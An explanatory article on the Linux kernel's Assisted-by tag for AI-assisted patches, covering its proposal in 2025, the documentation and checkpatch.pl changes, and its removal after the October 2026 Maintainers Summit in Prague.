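# The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag, its removal in October 2026, and Linus Torvalds on AI-written code

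## How does code get into the Linux kernel?

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux operating system. Its developers asked contributors to add a line called the Assisted-by tag to any code change that an AI tool had helped to make. The project's leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). On 13 October, in the mailing-list thread about removing the tag, Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and still leads it, defended AI tools and dismissed bans on them as "stupid rules", according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

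The tag went at the end of a commit message, the text that git, the kernel's version-control program, stores permanently with each change. Attendees at the Prague meeting suggested using the cover letter instead, an introductory email that isn't normally stored in git. Much of the later dispute is about that difference.

### One patch, from laptop to release

Suppose a developer named Ida Holm owns a weather sensor called the Frost 100. (Holm, the sensor and the other people in this example are fictional.) The sensor measures temperature and humidity, but Linux shows only the temperature because the driver, the kernel code that communicates with the device, doesn't use the humidity reading. Holm edits the driver on her own machine, builds a kernel with the change and checks that the humidity is correct.

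She now has two patches. A patch is a proposed change written out as the lines to remove and the lines to add, and kernel developers want only one logical change in each. Her first patch tidies the code that reads the chip, and the second adds humidity readings. *Posting patches*, a chapter of the Linux kernel documentation, requires the kernel to build and run after each patch, because people hunting for the origin of a bug may stop halfway through a series to test.

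Holm sends the patches by email, as plain text in the body of the message, so that reviewers can quote single lines when they reply. Before sending them, she uses one script in the kernel source to check her style and another to find out who should receive the emails. They go to a public mailing list and to the maintainer, the developer who accepts or rejects patches for that part of the kernel. The first email, numbered zero, is a cover letter that explains what the series of two patches is for and how she tested it.

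Reviewers answer on the list, and one asks why the driver ignores an error code. Holm has to reply, even if only to defend the code as it stands. *Submitting patches*, the kernel documentation's guide for contributors, warns that "ignoring reviewers is a good way to get ignored in return". Holm corrects the error handling and posts a second version with a note of what changed. A minor fix can get through this stage quickly, but a large or controversial change can take years.

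Once the maintainer, Paul Renner, is satisfied, he applies both patches to his own copy of the kernel source, called a tree. Each patch becomes a commit, a recorded change with its message attached. The kernel's code is divided into subsystems, such as networking and memory management, and most have a maintainer who keeps a separate tree of accepted patches. A tree called linux-next combines these so that conflicts between them show up early.

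The patch then waits for the next merge window. According to *How the development process works*, another chapter of the documentation, a new kernel comes out every two or three months, and each cycle opens with a merge window of about two weeks, when nearly all new features go in. Renner asks Torvalds to pull his tree. If Torvalds agrees, Holm's commits become part of the mainline, the official kernel.

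Only Torvalds can merge code into the mainline, but he seldom picks individual patches. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose 112 directly. For the rest he relied on subsystem maintainers, who pull from other maintainers below them, an arrangement that kernel developers call the chain of trust. The volume of changes seems to require it. A typical release around 2019 had about 13,000 changes, which arrived at close to 1,000 a day during the merge window. According to figures that Linux Stans took from LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, the 7.3 cycle in 2026 set a record by passing 18,500 changes before it ended.

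At the end of the window, Torvalds publishes the first release candidate, a test version whose name ends in -rc1. For the next six to ten weeks, he accepts little except fixes and issues a new candidate about once a week. He releases the final version when he considers the kernel stable enough, usually between -rc6 and -rc9. For version 5.4, the window closed on 30 September 2019 and the final release followed on 24 November. A crash fix could have gone in after the window closed, but Holm's patch added a new feature, so it had to go in during the window or wait for the next one.

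### What git keeps and what it does not

In the kernel's permanent history, Holm's second patch carries this message:

```
sensors: frost100: report humidity

The Frost 100 measures humidity as well as temperature, but the
driver passes on only the temperature. Read the second register
and report both values.

Signed-off-by: Ida Holm <ida@example.org>
Tested-by: Marek Dudek <marek@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Joan Pryce <joan@example.org>
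Link: (address of the emailed patch in the list archive)
Signed-off-by: Paul Renner <paul@example.org>
```

The first line is a summary that has to make sense on its own, and the paragraph below it gives the reason for the change. Kernel developers also call the whole text the changelog. The lines at the end are called tags, or trailers, and their fixed form lets scripts search for them. Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), a real patch to the kernel's documentation, is laid out the same way. Its tags start with the sign-off of its author, Christian Brauner, followed by three Reviewed-by lines and then the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation.

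Most of the tags record what a person did. Tested-by names someone who tried the patch and found that it worked, Reviewed-by someone who checked it for correctness, and Reported-by the user who noticed the bug. Acked-by records another developer's agreement, often that of a maintainer who did not handle the patch. Contributors need a person's permission to name them in a Tested-by, Reviewed-by or Acked-by tag. They usually don't need it for Reported-by, unless the user reported the bug in private, or for Cc, which shows that a person received a copy. Fixes identifies the earlier commit that introduced a bug, and Link gives the address of a discussion or a specification. Assisted-by was unusual because it recorded a tool's involvement in the work.

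Nobody can change a commit message later without leaving evidence. Git computes each commit's identifier from the code, the message and the previous commit's identifier, so changing one word in an old message would change the identifier of every commit built on it. After review, companies that ship Linux use the message to decide whether to apply a fix to an older kernel, and people investigating a bug years later read it to learn what the author intended.

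A cover letter introduces a whole series rather than a single patch, so when Renner applies Holm's patches, Holm's cover letter normally stays in the mailing list's public archive. *Posting patches* explicitly reminds contributors that text in a cover letter does not reach the kernel's changelogs. Remarks in a patch email below the line of three hyphens that marks the end of the commit message do not reach the changelogs either. Reviewers see these remarks, but git discards them.

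The cover letter is still public and not very hard to find, since the archive is searchable and many maintainers add a Link tag that leads from the commit back to the emailed patch. In *[RFC PATCH] docs*, a mailing-list thread from July 2025 about a possible tag for AI tools, one participant preferred to put notes on AI use in the cover letter rather than among the tags, partly because people could search for them there. But the reader has to know to look. A reviewer sees a note about AI help in either place, while an engineer who finds Holm's code five years later, working from git alone, sees only the commit message.

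### What a signature certifies

Maintainers cannot merge code without a Signed-off-by line. Whoever adds the line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), whose four short clauses cover the code's origin and licence but not its quality.

By signing, Holm certifies that she created the contribution, "in whole or in part", and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence indicated in the file. The DCO also covers contributors who build on earlier work that has a suitable open-source licence, and those who pass on, unmodified, a patch that someone else has certified. Every signer accepts that the contribution and the sign-off will stay on the public record indefinitely. Renner adds his own line below Holm's because he handled the patch on its way to Torvalds. The sign-offs, read from top to bottom, show the route the patch took.

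*AI Coding Assistants*, the documentation's page on such tools, says that AI agents must not add this tag because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The certificate's text supports the rule, since it is a first-person declaration about rights, and a program holds no rights and cannot answer for a false declaration. Holm also could not treat her assistant as a colleague who handed her a finished patch, because the clause for such patches requires "some other person" to have certified the code first. A human who submits AI-generated code therefore has to review it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

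Older copies of the contributor guide also require a real name, not a pseudonym. The project has since removed that requirement. A contributor named Blake got this wrong and acknowledged the change on the mailing list on 22 April 2026. A human must still sign off on the code, but the sign-off doesn't show how the code was written, so Holm's looks the same whether she typed every line of the driver or none.

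### Who makes the rules

*Submitting patches* describes Torvalds as "the final arbiter" of all changes to the kernel. In practice, subsystem maintainers make most decisions and can reject a patch long before Torvalds would see it. They often have their own expectations, which some subsystems publish in separate handbooks. On 2 July 2026, in the mailing list discussion of his patch, Brauner wrote that he wanted AI attribution handled the same way, with no kernel-wide rule and each subsystem free to require it.

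Questions that concern everybody tend to reach the Maintainers Summit, a yearly, invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers. If the summit agrees to change the written rules, someone still has to send a patch to the documentation, which goes through review like Holm's driver. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, sent one after the 2025 summit. Levin's *[PATCH] README* (2025), posted on 13 December, proposed guidance for AI tools and cited the consensus reached at the summit. Levin sent the patch to remove Assisted-by on 9 October 2026, the day after that year's summit in Prague.

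The Technical Advisory Board is an elected group of ten attached to the Linux Foundation, the industry body that supports the kernel. At a public session of the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference in Tokyo, board member Dan Williams said that the board has no formal authority (Daroc Alden, 2026, *Questions for the Technical Advisory Board*). He said its main use is to give outsiders somebody to ask when they want to know what "Linux" thinks. The members meet for an hour a month and otherwise respond to problems as they come up.

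They do have influence because of their standing as developers. Levin, Corbet, Kees Cook, Theodore Ts'o, Shuah Khan and Greg Kroah-Hartman were all on the board at the time of that session, though Corbet was about to leave after 18 years. All six took part in the October 2026 discussions, at the summit or on the mailing list.

### What a coding assistant does

A coding assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text and code that generates text in response to a request. The simplest kind suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. An agent can do more because its software lets the model open and edit files, run the compiler and the tests, read the error messages and try again. Holm could describe the missing humidity reading in a sentence and get back a working driver, split into two patches with commit messages.

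She could also write all the code herself and use the model only to correct her English. On 2 July 2026, Brauner and David Hildenbrand (2026), another kernel developer, discussed a half-joking set of labels for this range of LLM help. The mildest was for translating a commit message, the next two were for generating test cases and cleaning up logic, and the last was for a contributor who had used the model for everything and had no idea what any of it did. On 22 July, Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) wrote that he had been experimenting with shorter labels, such as design, code generation, tests and triage (sorting bug reports).

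Some uses of AI put no generated text into the patch. Dave Hansen, another member of the advisory board, told the Tokyo audience that he found AI helpful for locating the right passage in AMD and Intel processor manuals, which can run to thousands of pages. He said generating code is "a very different thing than using AI in your workflow". It is unclear whether a developer who did only what Hansen described would consider the resulting patch AI-assisted.

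The documentation's page on AI assistants also covers cases where the assistant both finds and fixes a bug. If the bug is not trivial, the assistant must try to write a small program that triggers it. It must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise it writes a fix, builds and tests it, commits it with a detailed message but no Signed-off-by, and looks up the maintainers who should receive it. It must then leave the result with the person who asked for it, because it must never send anything itself.

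## Where did the Assisted-by tag come from, and what did it ask for?

The tag's history begins with a patch that an LLM wrote and nobody labelled. In June 2025, Sasha Levin gave a talk about LLMs in kernel work at the Open Source Summit North America. One of his examples was a patch in Linux 6.15 that had his own name on it. A model had written all of it, including the commit message, and Levin had reviewed and tested the result, as Corbet reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025). (Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer, also writes for LWN.)

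The small patch moved some code from one of the kernel's hash-table interfaces to another. A hash table is a structure for looking things up quickly, and the old code gave its size as 128. The new interface needed the size as an exponent of two, so the model wrote 7, since 2 to the power of 7 is 128. The model also removed an operation that the change had made unnecessary. Levin told the audience that LLMs were good at small, well-defined tasks like this one but could not write a new device driver. When somebody asked about the licence of code from a model, he said he hadn't really thought about it and assumed he was free to use the code.

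Some LWN readers were more interested in the missing label. One was "baffled" that Levin had apparently seen no need to mention the model when he posted the patch. Another replied that an LLM was just a tool, and that nobody discloses which editor they use.

### Three names for a tag

On 24 July 2025, David Alan Gilbert proposed requiring contributors to disclose automatically generated code in the commit message with a Generated-by tag. Requiring disclosure "seems right", Gilbert wrote in *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025). He took no position on whether such tools were a good idea and didn't try to define when contributors had to disclose using one. The tag would also have covered older tools such as Coccinelle, which kernel developers have long used to make the same change in many files at once.

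In *[RFC 1/2] AI* (2025), Levin proposed a shared configuration that would give the kernel's rules directly to coding assistants. To disclose AI use, he wanted to reuse Co-developed-by, a tag that normally names a human co-author and comes with that person's own sign-off, but he specified that a model must not add a sign-off. Kees Cook replied by proposing a three-line file telling agents to read the same documentation as everybody else. He wanted to put "the burden of understanding on the Agents, not the humans".

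Vlastimil Babka, another maintainer, called Levin's patches "premature" because merging them would suggest the kernel now officially accepted work done with coding assistants. Lorenzo Stoakes, also a maintainer, wanted an official AI policy first and suggested settling it at the Maintainers Summit in December. Cook opposed any ban, which he called "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable".

The name Assisted-by came up almost in passing. Levin had sent a patch with a Co-developed-by line that named an LLM, which amused Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer who seemingly hadn't followed the debate. David Hildenbrand replied that a new tag, such as Assisted-by, would be more appropriate. Konstantin Ryabitsev had also suggested the name, although he preferred to keep such information in the cover letter.

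By early August, most participants seemed to favour recording the tool in the patch itself, Corbet wrote in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025). They had not agreed on how much help from a tool would require disclosure. Levin asked whether contributors would have to disclose code completion, and others brought up compiler warnings and editors that understand the programming language. Steve Rostedt suggested requiring disclosure if "AI creates any algorithm for you". Under that rule, a contributor would have had to disclose a generated sorting function but not a corrected comment. It would have been hard to decide whether the rule covered Levin's hash-table patch.

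### The summit in Tokyo

Levin opened the session on AI at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, held in Tokyo on 10 December, with a summary he had sent to the mailing lists a few days earlier. He saw some consensus that a person is responsible for every patch, whether or not an LLM helped to write it, and that patches produced by a machine with no human involvement are unwelcome. Maintainers keep the right to accept or reject machine-generated work. Levin also saw agreement that contributors should disclose their tools in some way, according to *Leading items* (2025), LWN's weekly edition of 18 December.

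Nobody in the room seems to have thought AI-written code was common yet. Torvalds said the conversation focused too much on it, since there was little of it in the kernel so far, and that other uses of AI, such as patch review, mattered more. When Christian Brauner asked who used LLMs for coding, about four developers raised their hands.

The developers agreed on disclosure but not on its form. Levin asked whether contributors should use Assisted-by for every tool or only for LLMs. Cook said he didn't mind which tag the group chose as long as he knew what to write. Torvalds answered that no tag was needed, because people could put the information in the changelog. Ryabitsev suggested placing it below the three hyphens, where git would discard it, while Arnd Bergmann wanted it in the permanent record. Torvalds thought they were all over-thinking the problem. He wanted the community to encourage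 disclosure and see what worked, without setting hard rules on its form.

Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some submitters might lie. Levin replied that the models would follow a disclosure rule if the documentation contained one. Dan Williams then suggested a rule that all changelogs should mention leprechauns.

Levin closed by promising a documentation patch that would ask LLM tools to add Assisted-by, and he said he would not try to enforce it. The request was therefore addressed mainly to software, and Torvalds had just said he saw no need for the tag.

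### From the README to a document of its own

Levin posted his first patch three days later, on 13 December. It added a section for AI tools to the README, the introductory file at the top of the kernel source. Corbet objected mildly because he expected such material to grow until it dominated a file that is "intended for humans". He suggested a separate document, with one line in the README pointing the tools to it.

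Levin did this in a second version on 23 December. The new 59-line file, coding-assistants.rst, is the source of the documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*. The pointer in the README was longer than Corbet's one line. It began with the word "CRITICAL" and included an instruction that any LLM reading it "MUST read and follow" the new document before contributing.

Corbet wrote that he would apply the patch "if nobody screams", and a couple of weeks later he reported that nobody had. Levin's *docs* (2025), the commit record, shows that the document entered Corbet's documentation tree on 6 January 2026. Corbet asked Torvalds to pull that tree on 9 February, and Linux 7.0, released on 12 April, was the first release to include the document.

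Most of its contents were not new. Code must be compatible with GPL-2.0-only, meaning version 2 of the GNU General Public License without the option of using a later version. Files need the right SPDX identifier, a standard comment that names the licence in a form programs can read. This version already left signing and responsibility to the human submitter. Contributors who wrote all their code by hand already had the same duties, apart from the ban on agents signing.

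The document's main addition was the attribution rule. The only reason Levin gave for it in the text was that attribution "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process". During the summer, other developers had proposed more specific uses, which the document doesn't mention. Rostedt thought the information could reveal patterns in the bugs that a particular tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart thought it could help trace copyright problems.

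### Reading the tag

Levin's document gave a template and an example:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

AGENT_NAME is the AI tool or framework the developer used, here Claude, Anthropic's assistant. MODEL_VERSION follows the colon without a space and identifies the exact model, here claude-3-opus. They are separate because one tool can offer several models, which may differ greatly in ability. Developers largely followed the template. Two tags from spring 2026 were "Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro" and "Claude:claude-4.6-sonnet".

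The square brackets mark optional parts, which name specialised analysis tools separated by spaces. The brackets do not appear in an actual tag. The example lists Coccinelle and sparse, a checker for certain kinds of mistake in kernel code. The document also mentions smatch and clang-tidy, which search for likely bugs without running the program. Levin's first draft included cppcheck, another such tool, and custom scripts, but the second version omitted both.

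Contributors were not supposed to list basic development tools (git, the compiler gcc, the build program make, and text editors). Nearly every kernel developer uses some of these, so listing them would have given readers very little information.

The format did not record what the model did. If Ida Holm, the fictional developer with the humidity sensor, had asked Claude to write her entire driver change, her tag would have been the same as if she had asked it for one line. Gilbert had wanted his tag to cover patches made only with older tools like Coccinelle, but Levin's version required an agent and a model, so those tools could be listed only alongside an AI.

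The part of the tag that named the agent and model lasted about six months. On 1 July 2026, Brauner proposed replacing it with the word "LLM". He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Jakub Kicinski had made the same complaint about advertising a year earlier, before the tag existed. Corbet accepted the change, and the example became "Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse", which still named the free analysis tools but not the AI model.

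### "Should" and "need to"

The document that Corbet applied in January 2026 said that contributions "should include" an Assisted-by tag, which doesn't support the common claim that the tag was mandatory from that month. Levin wrote "MUST NOT" in capitals when he dealt with sign-offs in the same file, so the weaker "should" looks deliberate. It also fits his promise in Tokyo not to enforce the rule. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), a press article on the policy in Linux 7.0, correctly reported that patches with AI help "should carry" the tag.

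Almost three months later, on 30 March 2026, Corbet proposed stronger wording in a short addition to *Submitting patches*, the main guide for contributors. Anyone who had used "any sort of advanced coding tool" would "need to acknowledge that use by adding an Assisted-by tag". Failure to do so could "impede the acceptance of" their work.

Corbet presented this as an existing rule that was missing from the guide. "We now require disclosure of the use of coding assistants," he wrote in *[PATCH] docs* (2026). He called the patch a minimal change that he hoped would make a few more contributors aware of the rule. The January date is an understandable mistake, because Corbet, who maintains the documentation, already considered disclosure a requirement. But a contributor who read the published text before April would have found only a recommendation.

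The addition was too late for Linux 7.0. Corbet sent it to Torvalds in *[GIT PULL] Documentation for 7.1* (2026) on 12 April, the day 7.0 came out. Torvalds announced 7.1 in *Linux 7.1* (2026) on 14 June. The statement that contributors "need to" use the tag had therefore been in a released kernel for less than four months when the maintainers in Prague agreed to drop the tag.

The only stated consequence of ignoring even the stronger wording was that a patch might have a harder time, and that depended on a maintainer noticing the omission. The two documents were also inconsistent. *AI Coding Assistants* kept its "should" after *Submitting patches* had moved to "need to", and "any sort of advanced coding tool" was a wider category than the AI tools Levin had written about. Nobody defined "advanced". Corbet's sentence might have covered a developer who had used only Coccinelle, yet left them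 no valid way to fill in the tag.

The strictest instruction to add the Assisted-by tag applied to AI assistants themselves. A later version of the Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants listed adding the tag among the steps that an assistant "MUST" follow when it found and fixed a bug. A few paragraphs earlier, the document still used "should" for the person submitting the fix.

### The script that rejected the tag

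Contributors who followed the rule early on ran into a problem with checkpatch.pl, the project's own script that developers use to check their style before posting. The script also checks that each tag is on a list of known tags and names someone with an email address. The tag introduced in Levin's document wasn't on the list and contained no address.

By 10 March 2026, the document had been in Corbet's tree for two months. That day, Bart Van Assche, a kernel developer, replied to Levin's December patch to say that he had run the script on a fix for the kernel's tracing code that carried the tag "Assisted-by: Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro". The script warned of a "non-standard signature", then reported an error because it could not read "Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro" as an email address. Van Assche asked whether anyone planned to add support for the tag.

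Levin had a fix ready the next day. Levin's *[PATCH v2] checkpatch* (2026) added the tag to the list and made the script skip the email check for it. It also added a warning for any Assisted-by line that did not begin with two pieces of text joined by a colon. Joe Perches, who maintains the script, approved the ten-line change.

The fix went into a development tree rather than straight into the mainline, so other people kept running into the same problem and fixing it again. Harry Wentland wrote a separate fix, which Corbet accepted into the documentation tree. Mark Brown then reported that the two versions conflicted in linux-next. Corbet replied that he hadn't realised somebody had already fixed the problem, and he withdrew his copy.

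Michael Bommarito sent another fix in early April and dropped it after Perches told him that linux-next already had one. On 17 April, Shashank Balaji sent a fix in *[PATCH] checkpatch* (2026), noting that both documents mentioned the tag but the script "still complains about it". Balaji had used Claude for the work, and his patch carried the tag that the script would have rejected. Perches turned down another version on 30 April, replying "Already done."

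At least five developers had now written the same fix. Perches was still pointing people to linux-next on 8 April, four days before the release of Linux 7.0, so 7.0 seems to have shipped with a document that recommended the tag and a script that reported it as an error. Contributors could ignore the error and send the patch anyway. But a newcomer had good reason to trust the script over a page of documentation, and the easiest way to clear the error was to delete the tag.

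The repaired script could check the format of an Assisted-by line, but not whether a patch without one should have had it. Brauner's July change also made the March check out of date, because the check required a colon and "LLM" on its own has none. Unless someone updated the script again, it would have warned developers who wrote the tag exactly as the new instructions required.

### The other document on disclosure

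Linux 7.0 came with a second document on the subject, generated-content.rst, which is easy to confuse with Levin's file. In *[GIT PULL] Documentation for 7.0* (2026), Corbet described generated-content.rst as documentation of the policies on generative tools, and Levin's file as a separate document "intended for consumption by generative tools".

The members of the Technical Advisory Board wrote generated-content.rst together, and Dave Hansen formatted and submitted it. After several rounds of review, Corbet added it to his tree on 20 January 2026, two weeks after adding Levin's. Some reviewers feared that it would leave maintainers too weak against a flood of poor AI-generated patches, so Hansen added a section similar to a text that Stoakes had posted. Torvalds argued that month against turning kernel documentation into a statement about AI. Hansen wrote in his commit message that the document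 contained "no new or unique rules", according to the file's history in the Linux kernel documentation (2026).

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open in cover letters and changelogs, in ordinary prose, about the origin of their work, but it doesn't mention Assisted-by. Contributors can name the tools they used, identify which parts of the patch came from them and explain how they tested the result. If most of the code came from a single prompt or a few short ones, they should include the prompts. After a longer session, a summary is enough.

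Under Levin's document, Holm would have added one line at the end of her commit message. The advisory board wanted her to say more: that Claude had written, say, the function that reads the humidity register, what she had asked it for, and that she had checked the readings on a real sensor. That explanation would have been much more useful to a reviewer, but a script could count only the single line.

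The board also tried to define how much help counts. Its guidelines apply when a tool, rather than one of the people who signed off on the patch, created "a meaningful amount of content". They cover a function written by a chatbot and a source file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up. They also cover tool use that doesn't involve AI, including Coccinelle scripts and the automatic corrections that checkpatch.pl can make. If a tool found the bug, the changelog should mention that too, even if a human wrote the fix.

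The guidelines don't cover spelling and grammar corrections, code completion, reformatting or the mechanical renaming of variables. Contributors need not mention using a model to correct the English in a commit message, but they should mention using one to translate a message they wrote in Portuguese. For doubtful cases, the advice is to "choose transparency".

Maintainers can respond to such a patch however they like. They may treat it like any other, reject it outright, ask for extra tests or put it behind human-written work in the queue. They may also ask how the model was trained, or suggest a better prompt instead of a code fix. Contributors should not send anything they cannot explain and defend. If they do, a maintainer can reject the whole series without a detailed review.

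For about six months, neither document linked to the other, so a contributor could follow one without learning that the other existed. Stoakes's *[PATCH] docs* (2026), posted on 2 July, added links in both directions, and Corbet applied it on 22 July. Another patch that month proposed removing the attribution rule from Levin's document. A reviewer replied that generated-content.rst "still clearly requests" disclosure of code-generation tools, and that contributors would need reminding of this even if the tag disappeared.

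## What was decided in October 2026, and what still applies?

Kernel developers began arguing over the future of the Assisted-by tag in July 2026, three months before the Prague summit. On 1 July, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". He wasn't attached to the wording and offered "Assisted-by: Coding Assistant" as an alternative. He wrote that either would keep the "careful review" signal for people who wanted to look harder at LLM-generated work, without "this slew of metadata".

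Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, went further the next day. His patch, *[PATCH] Documentation* (2026), deleted the requirement, removing 22 lines from coding-assistants.rst and 10 from *Submitting patches*. Layton saw little point in tracking AI use until developers knew what they wanted to do with the information. Brauner more or less agreed, having written that morning that he would rather have no kernel-wide rule.

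Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected. Layton had complained that not everybody followed the rule, and Kroah-Hartman replied, "Then let's move to get people to follow it." Laurent Pinchart pointed out that Layton had forgotten the checkpatch.pl script.

Layton's proposed removal stalled, while the shorter tag slowly went ahead. On 7 July Jonathan Corbet wrote that he could apply Brauner's patch "if that's truly the consensus", but admitted he hadn't entirely kept up with the discussion over the holiday weekend. On 22 July Brauner told him to reword the commit message as he saw fit and resubmit the patch. Layton added that checkpatch.pl flagged the short form, and asked whether they could fix that too.

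Corbet reposted the patch later that day, still without a change to the script. He was "nervous" about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set this sort of policy. He asked the Technical Advisory Board whether it was happy with the change. One maintainer had been stripping Assisted-by tags out of patches before applying them, which Corbet said "would seem to undermine the whole policy". He asked that maintainer whether a shorter tag would be enough to end the practice.

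David Hildenbrand and Mauro Carvalho Chehab approved the patch within two days, and by August the linux-next documentation contained the short form. The short form didn't have very committed supporters. Brauner had written the new rule but would have preferred to have no rule, and Layton, one of the three reviewers named in the commit message, had tried to delete it.

### The summit in Prague

Much of the press coverage of the Prague discussion goes back to a single LWN report by Corbet, who took part in the argument himself and maintains the documents it was about. Linux Stans published the fullest summary of that report.

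Most of the day's discussion was about LLMs. Corbet said the project should either enforce the Assisted-by requirement or drop it. Enforcement would have been a lot of work, because only about 10 percent of the commits in the 7.3 cycle carried the tag and few maintainers were asking submitters whether they had used AI. Brauner said the tag had become pointless. Shuah Khan still found it useful, but most of the others thought it was no longer needed.

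Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested that the kernel should have a Not-assisted-by tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said he would find such a tag useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. When the group met in Tokyo ten months earlier, Bergmann had wanted AI use in the permanent record.

The Assisted-by requirement "will be removed", but maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", according to LWN's report. The developers agreed that this information "does not need to be recorded in the changelog". Putting it in the cover letter was only a suggestion from the discussion. The quotations are from key sentences of the report reproduced in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that is very critical of the decision.

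The summit decided to remove the tag but was much vaguer about what would replace it. The suggestion also doesn't fit every patch. Ida Holm, the fictional developer with the humidity sensor, had a cover letter to write in because she sent a series of two patches, but a developer who sends a single patch usually doesn't write one. The nearest equivalent is a remark below the three hyphens.

### Levin's patch and the argument over it

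Sasha Levin, who works at Nvidia, posted the removal patch on 9 October. He had written the attribution rule less than a year earlier. In his note to the list, he gave the summit's consensus as the reason and said the text requiring the tag should be removed.

The thread passed 50 messages, with replies from Kroah-Hartman, Corbet, Kees Cook, Theodore Ts'o and others, and people were still posting on 16 October. Pinchart was the main opponent. OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), a Russian news report, says he accepted that nobody could force every contributor to be honest but thought the community should still state formally what it expected. Linus Torvalds was answering Pinchart in his sarcastic reply of 13 October, which produced most of the headlines.

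Levin also sent a revised version. The first version removed references to the tag from the documentation, according to Linux Stans. The revision, which Linuxiac described on 16 October, also removed the tag's handling from checkpatch.pl, the file Layton had missed in July. Levin now supported the change with figures on how few commits carried the tag, and noted that some contributors didn't know about the rule while others deliberately ignored it.

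By then Kroah-Hartman supported removal. Linuxiac reported his change of position but gave no reason. In July he had wanted to get people to follow the rule, and the October figures suggest that most still weren't following it, which may well have changed his mind. Several other prominent maintainers also backed the revised patch.

### What the patch deletes and what it leaves

By September 2026 the tag appeared in three passages of the documentation and in one script. Levin's patch was supposed to remove it from all four places. The patch did not change the rules about who is responsible for the code.

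| Text or code | Where it is | Under Levin's patch |
|---|---|---|
| The "Attribution" section, with the tag's format and an example | coding-assistants.rst | Goes |
| The instruction to AI assistants to add the tag when they commit a bug fix | coding-assistants.rst | Goes, if Levin caught every reference |
| "Using Assisted-by", with the words "need to" and the warning about acceptance | *Submitting patches* | Goes |
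| The special handling of the tag | checkpatch.pl | Goes, in the revised version |
| The ban on sign-offs by AI agents | coding-assistants.rst | Stays |
| The human submitter's duty to review the code, check its licensing, sign it and take full responsibility | coding-assistants.rst | Stays |
| Signed-off-by and the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) | *Submitting patches* | Stays |
| The request to explain which tools produced what | generated-content.rst | Stays |
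| The maintainer's freedom to reject a patch or ask for more | generated-content.rst | Stays |

Two of these deletions have side effects. One removed "Using Assisted-by", the passage Corbet added to *Submitting patches* in the spring, which sent readers to the document on coding assistants. Unless Levin left another pointer to that document, newcomers who read only *Submitting patches* may once again not find out that anyone wants to know about AI use.

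Readers of coding-assistants.rst, including AI agents, can still find the guidelines on disclosure through the file's link to generated-content.rst. The link, which Lorenzo Stoakes added in July, is near the top of the file, outside the section that Levin was deleting.

If the revised patch simply undoes Levin's March fix to checkpatch.pl, the script's old warnings will also return for anyone who keeps using the tag and for any subsystem that decides to ask for it. Nobody has banned the tag, but the project's own tool would then presumably treat it as a mistake.

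### What AI assistants still have to do

The tag's removal cuts only half a sentence from the nine-step procedure for assistants that find and fix bugs. Most of the rest is stricter than the attribution rule was. Assistants must first read the whole process documentation and not rely on passages found by keyword search. An assistant that finds a bug must also write a fix. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this step is "not optional" because an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it.

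The fix must not add build warnings. The assistant must check that the fix works, either by running the small program that triggers the bug or by repeating the complete analysis, and must drop any fix that fails. It must then consult the kernel's threat model to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability, because security bugs go through a separate reporting process.

One step is a disclosure rule: if the assistant could not build the fix, test it or reproduce the bug, it must say so explicitly. The reason given is that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". This is arguably more useful to a reviewer than the tag, because "Assisted-by: LLM" would have been identical on a fix tested on real hardware and on one that nobody had compiled.

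The procedure works only if the assistant reads it and the person in charge doesn't tell the assistant to skip steps. A human still decides what to post and what to tell the maintainers.

### Did the patch go in?

The Assisted-by tag was very probably removed in the second half of October 2026, though the evidence is thinner than the headlines suggest. Some outlets prematurely described the change as finished. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described it in the present tense on 15 October, but a day later Linuxiac still warned readers not to confuse the proposal with "a completed, merged change". The French site Goodtech, in *« Totalement stupide »* (2026), reported the tag's disappearance on 19 October, but based this on the agreement in Prague.

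The best evidence for a merge is a Russian news report of 26 October. Antipov (2026), in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат*, reported that the developers had removed the requirement from the documentation and from the script that checks patches. He linked to a commit in Torvalds's tree whose identifier begins with 1e035297ffda. If he is right, the patch was merged between 16 and 26 October. He didn't give a date, and the exact day is not established.

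Those dates suggest that the change went into Linux 7.4. Its two-week merge window closed on 1 November, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), so it must have opened around 18 October. It was the busiest on record, with 19,671 commits since 7.3. A documentation change could in theory have gone into 7.3 in the last days before that release, but this is much less likely.

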